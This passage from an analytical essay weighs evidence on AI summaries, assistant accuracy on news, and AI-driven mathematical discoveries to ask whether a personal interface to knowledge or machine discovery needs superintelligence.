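A study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, comes closer than user counts to showing whether people have stopped reading the sources. Chapekis and Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025 these adults made 68,879 Google searches, and about 18% of the results pages had an AI summary at the top.

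| What the user did | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked on a source link inside the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session on that page | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

The comparison doesn't prove that the summaries caused the whole difference. Google showed them for 53% of searches with ten words or more but only 8% of searches with one or two words. Someone who types "facebook" wants to go to a website, while someone who types a long question may be satisfied with a sentence. Google rejected the study, saying its method was flawed and its searches unrepresentative.

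More recent figures also suggest that summaries reduce clicks. Ahrefs, which sells software for improving a site's position in search results, compared search terms that trigger a summary with similar ones that don't. It estimated in early 2025 that a summary reduces clicks on the top result by 34.5%, and raised the estimate to 58% using data from that December. Ahrefs' customers have a strong interest in this number, and the study was again a comparison of different searches, not an experiment. Google claims that its AI features lead people to search more often, but The Decoder points out that more searches do not mean more visits to websites.

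The 1% figure is the most revealing because it shows that readers almost never opened the sources beside a summary, though they could have done so to check it. For these searches, most people in Pew's data had already stopped judging sources themselves.

#### Wikipedia's readers

Wikipedia is a useful test because it carries no advertising, is free to read and supplies much of the material in AI answers. In *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025), Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. The foundation found the decline only after it improved its detection of bots. Many of the visits that had made traffic look healthy in May and June 2025 came from bots built to pass as people.

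Miller blamed both AI answers and younger people's habit of looking for information on social video sites, so the 8% doesn't measure AI's effect alone. Tarkowski and Valdelli's July 2026 white paper for the Wikimedia movement narrows the cause somewhat, because it reported that a falling share of readers arrive from search engines. Even if Wikipedia's total traffic had stayed the same, visits from search engines would have fallen by a quarter in three years.

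Cowen thought that AI companies in a competitive market might use other people's writing without giving them credit, and that the supply of new writing could suffer. If that happens, the interface will get worse for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. A superintelligent interface could reason better about old articles, but it would still have no news report of a council meeting that no journalist attended.

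#### How personal are these products?

Much of this evidence concerns composed answers, and a Google summary is hardly a personal interface if everyone who types the same question sees much the same text. The figures for clicks and for Wikipedia show that people will accept an answer in place of sources, but not that they want a system that knows them well.

The personal part also exists, on a smaller scale, in products that remember past conversations, in Pulse, and in the homemade newsletters that Nielsen describes. None of these came from a superintelligence. The patient with kidney disease could already give an assistant a list of medicines and ask it to watch for new warnings about them, though it might miss some.

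### How often the answers are wrong

People can adopt an interface that isn't good enough, as Cerf expects them to. One could therefore still make the more careful claim that a trustworthy personal interface requires superintelligence, even though today's products look like personal interfaces.

#### The EBU and BBC tests

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is the largest test of AI answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put questions to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They judged about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of fact from opinion, and context.

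Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, with serious faults in 31% of answers, such as a missing reference or a link to an article that did not support the claim. Major inaccuracies affected 20%. Some assistants named Francis as the current pope after he had died. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The assistants declined to answer only about 0.5% of the questions.

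In a smaller test the BBC had run several months earlier, 51% of the answers had significant problems. In the BBC's part of the larger test, 37% did. Because of that rapid improvement, and because the systems in both tests are now well over a year old, neither figure is a good estimate of how often an assistant gets the news wrong in December 2026. The tests are more useful for showing what kinds of mistake to look for.

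Preventing most of those mistakes did not take great intelligence. A careful trainee can check whether an article supports a sentence, or look at the date on a report about the pope. An assistant that made these checks before answering would have avoided many of the faults the journalists found.

#### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) describes a newer test of consistency, made up of 544 questions that Google researchers chose because people find them easy and at least one AI model had got them wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%.

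Small error rates add up in much the same way for someone who uses an interface all day. If each answer has a 97% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that five answers in a row are correct is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, and for twenty answers it is about 54%. A product can therefore seem almost perfect in a demonstration and still mislead a regular user every couple of days.

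The researchers selected questions that a model had already answered incorrectly, so everyday questions are probably easier for AI on average. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. These mistakes matter a great deal for camera glasses or a photographed prescription, but much less for a typed question about train times.

Even so, the exam poses a problem for the view that today's AI already makes an adequate interface. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The worst performance matters to a user who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

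Some of the inconsistency may have a commercial cause. Computing power is scarce, and Nielsen complains that companies sometimes pass a question to a cheaper model without telling the user, who gets a poorer answer on the same screen. He proposes a label showing which model replied and how much reasoning it did. That would help users judge an answer without any improvement in AI.

#### Uneven use at work

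Fewer people use AI at work than one might expect if its answers were reliable enough for serious purposes. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees in the United States used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). A quarter of all firms use AI, compared with more than 60% in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

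This is weaker evidence than the error rates. Roofers and bus drivers don't spend much of the day looking things up, and an employer may forbid AI for privacy reasons. Publishers suffer badly from factual errors, yet they are among the first to adopt AI, possibly because they have editors who can catch the mistakes. If poor reliability were the main obstacle, we would expect them to be among the last.

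### The standard of a good librarian

Human reference services are a natural standard for the reliability that personal interfaces lack, and they are less accurate than many people assume. In *Unobtrusive Reference Testing*, Hernon and McClure (1986) had people pose as ordinary library readers and ask factual questions with known answers. Library staff answered about 55% correctly.

Librarians disputed whether this was a fair test, since most readers want guidance more than a single fact. *Reference Is Better Than We Thought* (Richardson, 2002) measured whether librarians recommended an accurate source or a sound way of searching, and found that they did about 90% of the time. So a librarian who answers a question incorrectly may still direct the reader to a book that has the correct answer.

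By coincidence, 55% of the answers in the EBU and BBC tests had no significant problem. The two figures aren't comparable, because the journalists asked about recent events and penalised poor context and sourcing as well as factual errors. But these studies give little support to the idea that AI must become superintelligent to match a reference desk on simple factual questions, and it may already match one.

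Librarians still seem to be better at showing where an answer comes from and saying when they haven't found one. Richardson's 90% depends on the source being right, and sourcing was the assistants' most common failure. A sensible target for an interface is a good librarian with plenty of time, who reads documents before citing them, gives the same answer from one day to the next, and refers hard cases to a specialist. That is a human standard, though meeting it on every subject would be a real achievement. With 86% consistency on easy questions, the best models had apparently not reached it in November 2026.

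There is a good argument for holding a machine to a higher standard than a librarian, because a popular interface may repeat the same mistake to millions of people instead of one. If one answer in a thousand contained a serious error, 4 billion requests a week would produce 4 million serious errors, many of them about health or money. People may also check a machine's answers less often than a librarian's, since they clicked on a summary's sources in only 1% of visits. A government could reasonably decide that an interface used by a billion people has to be more reliable than any human adviser.

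Such an interface would have a narrow superhuman ability, as pocket calculators do at arithmetic, but it would not need to be superintelligent.

Nielsen's "true personal assistant" sets the highest standard, because its user would trust it unreservedly. No human assistant deserves that much trust, and sensible employers don't give it. They ask for receipts, limit what the assistant can spend and get a second opinion before surgery. People could take similar precautions with an AI, for example by requiring it to show the passage behind each claim and the audit trail that Cerf recommends. With these precautions, an interface can be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong.

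## Which changes in knowledge-seeking would require more than ordinary advanced AI?

A personal interface to knowledge needs only the abilities of a good librarian. Discovery by machines, and people's reliance on AI answers without checking them, seem more likely to need superintelligence because they go beyond what any human knows or can verify. But both now happen in mathematics, with AI that is far better than people at solving stated problems and has not shown the same lead across other fields.

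### Machine discovery in mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI proved that it does not. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the solution as a vortex that starts from rest under a smooth outside force. It spirals inward and stretches until its speed grows without limit, although its total energy stays finite. No real fluid can do this, so the result shows where the equations stop being a good model.

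OpenAI's researchers began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the institute's prize problems. They assigned groups of agents to all the open problems. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents then settled an easier question about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. The researchers moved agents from the other prize problems, gave them that solution, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the start.

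In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The model therefore made progress on about one problem in eleven.

These totals mix famous problems with obscure ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, so it doesn't compare machines working alone with people working alone.

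### Machine discovery in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on 50 unpublished physics problems collected from specialists. Each has a definite answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialities much longer. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, got 49 right with web search, at an average cost of $2.33, and 46 without it. The one problem it failed both times was to identify the differential equation that had produced a given curve.

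Most of these answers were not machine discoveries, because the specialists who set the problems already knew them. Chandra and colleagues found the exceptions by accident, when several of the model's answers that they had marked wrong turned out to be right and the errors were in the specialists' own solutions. The model was apparently the first to answer those problems correctly.

Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result by known techniques. When they wrote in October, AI agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in physics. They say this is because calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something calculable. In their experience, agents that propose new problems dwell on details that physicists find dull. Agents are also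 poor at giving up on a problem that is too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting.

They admit they can't quantify these impressions. But the difference between the two subjects fits their explanation, because mathematicians had already written down thousands of precise questions for AI to work on.

### Scale, narrow ability or superintelligence?

The Navier–Stokes result could look like ordinary AI run on an enormous scale. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years.

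Scale doesn't explain the October results, though. Each took about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro subscriber, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The results also don't look like the product of blind search. A search program is best at finding counterexamples, since it can try one candidate after another, but only 21% of the October results were counterexamples. For the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI's results than of human results over the past decade.

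Some mathematicians saw real originality. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in two "deeply creative" solutions to almost unrelated problems. He had not thought of using it there.

So this is best described as narrow superhuman ability at solving stated mathematical problems. It is not superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which would require a similar lead in virtually all domains, including choosing problems, an ability physicists find lacking.

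Smaller discoveries require even less advanced AI. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes open-source systems that get new results from models already on sale. One system, Danus, organises copies of a model like a research group, with junior students, an administrator and an outside consultant who share a record of verified facts. Using GPT-5.5, it took about five days to solve a combinatorics problem that the strongest version of GPT-5.5 had not solved by itself. Liu helped to build Danus and chose the examples, so they show that such discoveries are possible but not how often they happen.

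### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that superhuman results do not require one superhuman agent. Developers make AI by choosing training data, designing models and testing them, and AI can take over these tasks one by one. Once it does most of them, it can produce new services on demand, such as designing circuits or finding mistakes in proofs.

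Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including developing more services. But each would have a limited task, and none would need long-term goals of its own. He hoped this would make very capable AI easier to control.

The Navier–Stokes project partly fits Drexler's description. An internal model found the proof, OpenAI's tool Codex collected useful ideas from the different groups, GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into a form that a computer could check, and people decided what to work on. However, Drexler expected many specialised systems, and today's leading models are generalists that can each do physics, write software and answer email. The specialisation comes mostly from the roles that people assign to copies of a model, and a company might find it simpler to give a whole project to one agent.

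Drexler's central point still holds. A machine discovery in mathematics requires services that are superhuman at mathematics, but none of them needs to be able to negotiate a treaty. If the available services ever outperformed people by a wide margin in virtually every domain, they would together meet Bostrom's 2014 definition, which leaves open how a superintelligence is built. Drexler therefore shows that nobody has to build a single all-powerful agent, but not that a task requiring every kind of ability could be done without services that together have them all.

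### Believing what one cannot check

People relied on conclusions they could not check long before AI. *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, describes a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how long certain particles last. No author could have done the whole experiment alone, and each had to trust colleagues for much of it. Hardwig argued that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think somebody else does. He concluded that relying on an expert is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself.

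The philosopher Linda Zagzebski went further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In her view, a person should treat someone as an authority if they conclude, on careful reflection, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing that person than by working it out themselves. The authority's belief then replaces their own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Suppose a pharmacist is right about drug safety 95% of the time and a patient is right 60% of the time. A patient who overrules the pharmacist whenever they disagree will be right only 60% of the time.

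This leaves the patient with no defence against an authority who makes a serious mistake, and critics have objected to it for that reason. But at least another pharmacist could notice the mistake.

Nobody could do so if no human expert could follow the reasoning. In Hardwig's example, someone understood each part of the experiment, so the trust always led back to a person with evidence. If a machine recommends a dose using a model of the body that no specialist can follow, the trust leads back only to the machine. Zagzebski's test could still favour believing the machine, since the test depends on who is more likely to be right. But she was writing about people, whom we trust partly because they are like us, and that reason doesn't obviously extend to machines.

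The remaining evidence is the machine's record. Suppose experts check 300 of its answers and find no mistakes. If it were wrong 1% of the time, it would pass that test only about 5% of the time, so its error rate on such answers is probably below 1%. The test doesn't show that it does as well on answers nobody can check, because those may be harder.

Breadth across other fields would add nothing to the case for trusting the machine on doses, so a narrow superhuman ability is still enough.

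### Proofs that only a computer has read

Mathematics has a stronger safeguard than a good record. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step against fixed rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, and their sum as 2(*a* + *b*). The kernel confirms that the definition of "even" and the laws of arithmetic allow each step. It checks a proof millions of lines long in the same way.

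The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, is the extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge's attempts to get a readable version from Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a readable version.

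Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Only people can judge this, but the statement is short, and specialists have examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared them.
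- Every step is valid. Several checking programs accepted the proof, including some by outsiders in other programming languages, so a bug in one of them could not explain the result.

People therefore had to understand what the theorem claims, but not why it is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) shows how large the gap between the two can be. Rubinstein's independent checks all passed. He also used AI to write a 265-page guide to the proof, but the guide relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

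Mathematicians had a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Liu recounts the long debate that followed over whether a proof that nobody can survey counts as a proof. The problem was milder because Appel and Haken had devised the strategy themselves, and the computer only worked through a huge number of cases.

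Some machine discoveries are easier to follow. Also in 2026, Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a certain kind of algebraic formula can be reversed. A mathematician can check their explicit counterexample by doing the algebra.

People can also come to understand AI results later. Two months after the Navier–Stokes announcement, mathematicians at Fudan University published *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which keeps two of OpenAI's ideas and simplifies much of the rest. For some results, then, people may rely on AI without checking for only a short time. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) gives a practical reason to keep trying to understand the new ideas, which is that mathematicians who understood them could use them to do new things. He adds that this reason disappears if people are happy to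 leave the understanding to AI as well.

A Lean check covers the formal proof, but not an accompanying explanation in English. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points to a step in OpenAI's written proof where the Lean version proves a weaker statement by a different argument. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but someone who reads only the English can't assume that a computer has checked every sentence.

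### Fields without a proof checker

A computer can settle whether a proof is valid by checking that each step follows from stated definitions and axioms. A safe dose of a drug can't be derived this way because it depends on how real kidneys behave, and a logical argument from a wrong assumption about them could lead to a fatal dose. Most questions in medicine, history and politics also depend on facts that can't be derived from axioms.

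Physics is somewhere in between. Specialists can check a calculation, but only an experiment can show whether the theory behind it describes the world. Some answers in other fields are also much easier to check than to find. For example, anyone can test a proposed password by typing it in.

Even in mathematics, only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Liu reports that within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

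Another option is to have AI check AI. In OSVerify, a system that Liu also worked on, one agent proposes errors in a written proof and another tests whether they are real. In all eleven OpenAI manuscripts it examined, it found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. This kind of checking could extend to medicine or law because it does not need a formal language. But it does not guarantee correctness, and its value depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. If each system misses 10% of errors, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same ones.

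### When people would have nothing to add

Narrow superhuman ability has been enough for the changes so far. The best argument that a fundamental change requires superintelligence uses a higher standard, under which a change is fundamental only if people add nothing to any step of any inquiry. That standard is close to the "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues considered, and meeting it is what Good's "last invention" would mean for science.

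Breadth matters here because a small human share of the work can slow a whole project. Suppose AI does 95% of the work on a new drug instantly and people do the other 5% at their usual speed. The project can then go at most 20 times faster, so work that once took twenty years still takes one. People also remain essential, and the result still depends on whatever they do better than AI, such as judging which side effects patients will tolerate. Only a system at least as good as people at virtually everything would remove the need for people to do the last 5%.

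This argument is sound, but it supports the need for breadth better than the need for a large lead over human experts. If AI matched the best experts in every field, a research team could usually run another copy instead of hiring a person. A person might still be useful for catching mistakes that all the copies make, at least until the AI had a clear lead. Replacing people completely therefore requires something close to superintelligence, and possibly superintelligence itself.

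In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world where machines do every practical job better than people. Nobody there needs to study to earn a living, cure a disease or make a good decision. People might not even need to study to gain knowledge, if technology could put it directly into their brains. They could still learn out of curiosity or for pleasure, much as they now do crosswords. But nothing practical would depend on what they learned, and that would be a fundamental change even if their days looked much the same.

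Mathematicians are already debating whether their subject could survive as a pastime. djbinder compares them with professional Go players, who can keep competing with each other however strong machines become. Mathematics is different because a theorem stays proved, and a person who proves it again adds no new result. But *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, "not theorems, by themselves". If Thurston is right, mathematicians still have work to do when no person understands a proof.

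The usual reply to the argument for superintelligence is that people would still choose the questions. They did in 2026. OpenAI's researchers picked Navier–Stokes, and mathematicians had posed the October problems long before, though they had not asked OpenAI to solve them. Aaronson reports that the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

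But choosing questions is partly a skill, and a superintelligence in the 2014 sense would presumably be better than people at much of it. Given a patient's aims, it could work out which facts matter most for the treatment. It would have less of an advantage in deciding the aims, because whether two more years of life are worth a harsh treatment depends on what the patient values. The patient doesn't need to be cleverer than the machine to have the final say on that. The reply therefore succeeds if it means that people would still decide what they want, but it is much weaker if it means that they would still be the best judges of what to investigate.

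### What no intelligence could deliver

Some questions would remain unanswered no matter how capable the machine was, because the evidence doesn't contain the answers. Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski study this problem in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, using cases where data are missing.

Suppose 1,000 kidney patients take a new drug. Researchers manage to follow 800 of them and find that 80, or 10%, were harmed. Nobody knows what happened to the other 200. If none of them was harmed, the true rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. If all of them were, it is 280 in 1,000, or 28%. In general,

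$$m r \;\le\; \text{true rate} \;\le\; m r + (1 - r)$$

where $r$ is the share of people whose outcome is known and $m$ is the rate of harm among them. The gap between the two limits equals the share who are missing. A study of a million patients with the same drop-out rate would leave the gap at 20 percentage points.

Researchers often assume that the missing people resemble the rest, which gives a single figure of 10%. That figure may be badly wrong if patients dropped out because the drug made them ill. A more cautious assumption is that the rate among the missing is within 10 percentage points of the rate among the rest, or between 0% and 20%. The overall rate would then be between 8% and 12%. This range is narrower only because of the assumption, and greater intelligence wouldn't make that assumption true.

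Dominitz and Manski show how wide the gap can be. In a May 2024 poll, 54.4% of those who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people the pollsters approached had answered. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't answer, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

The same arithmetic applies to a machine's own record. If experts can check only a fifth of its answers and find them all correct, its overall error rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 80%. To narrow that range, they have to assume that the answers they can't check are much like the ones they can.

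Dominitz and Manski doubt that the current kind of AI will outperform people at finding credible assumptions, though they allow that a future approach nobody can yet imagine might. They may underestimate how much AI could help recover missing data. An agent that tracked down the 200 missing patients, or found their hospital records, would shrink the gap without any new theory of intelligence.

Even a superintelligence could not observe both what happened to a patient who took a drug and what would have happened to the same patient without it. A well-run trial that assigns treatments at random can estimate the drug's average effect, but not its effect on any particular patient.

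Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence. The examples in this table are new.

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | How fast information can travel, and how much computing a given amount of energy and space allows | News from a planet 100 light years away is at least 100 years old |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace | A side effect that takes 20 years to appear |
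| Physical manipulation | What anyone can build, and how quickly | A new particle accelerator needs materials, energy and years of construction |
| Ignorance and measurement | Prediction from incomplete or imprecise observations | What two people said in an unrecorded conversation in 1870 |
| Complexity | Problems that a computer could solve only in an impractical amount of time | Perfect play in chess on ever larger boards |
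| Logic | Questions that no general method can settle | Whether any given computer program will eventually stop |

They point out that such a list does not settle whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible. Complexity limits often describe the worst case, and a good approximation may take far less computing. A sufficiently accurate simulation of the body could also replace some of the waiting in drug research. But researchers would first have to measure enough real bodies to build it, and check whether its long-term predictions came true.
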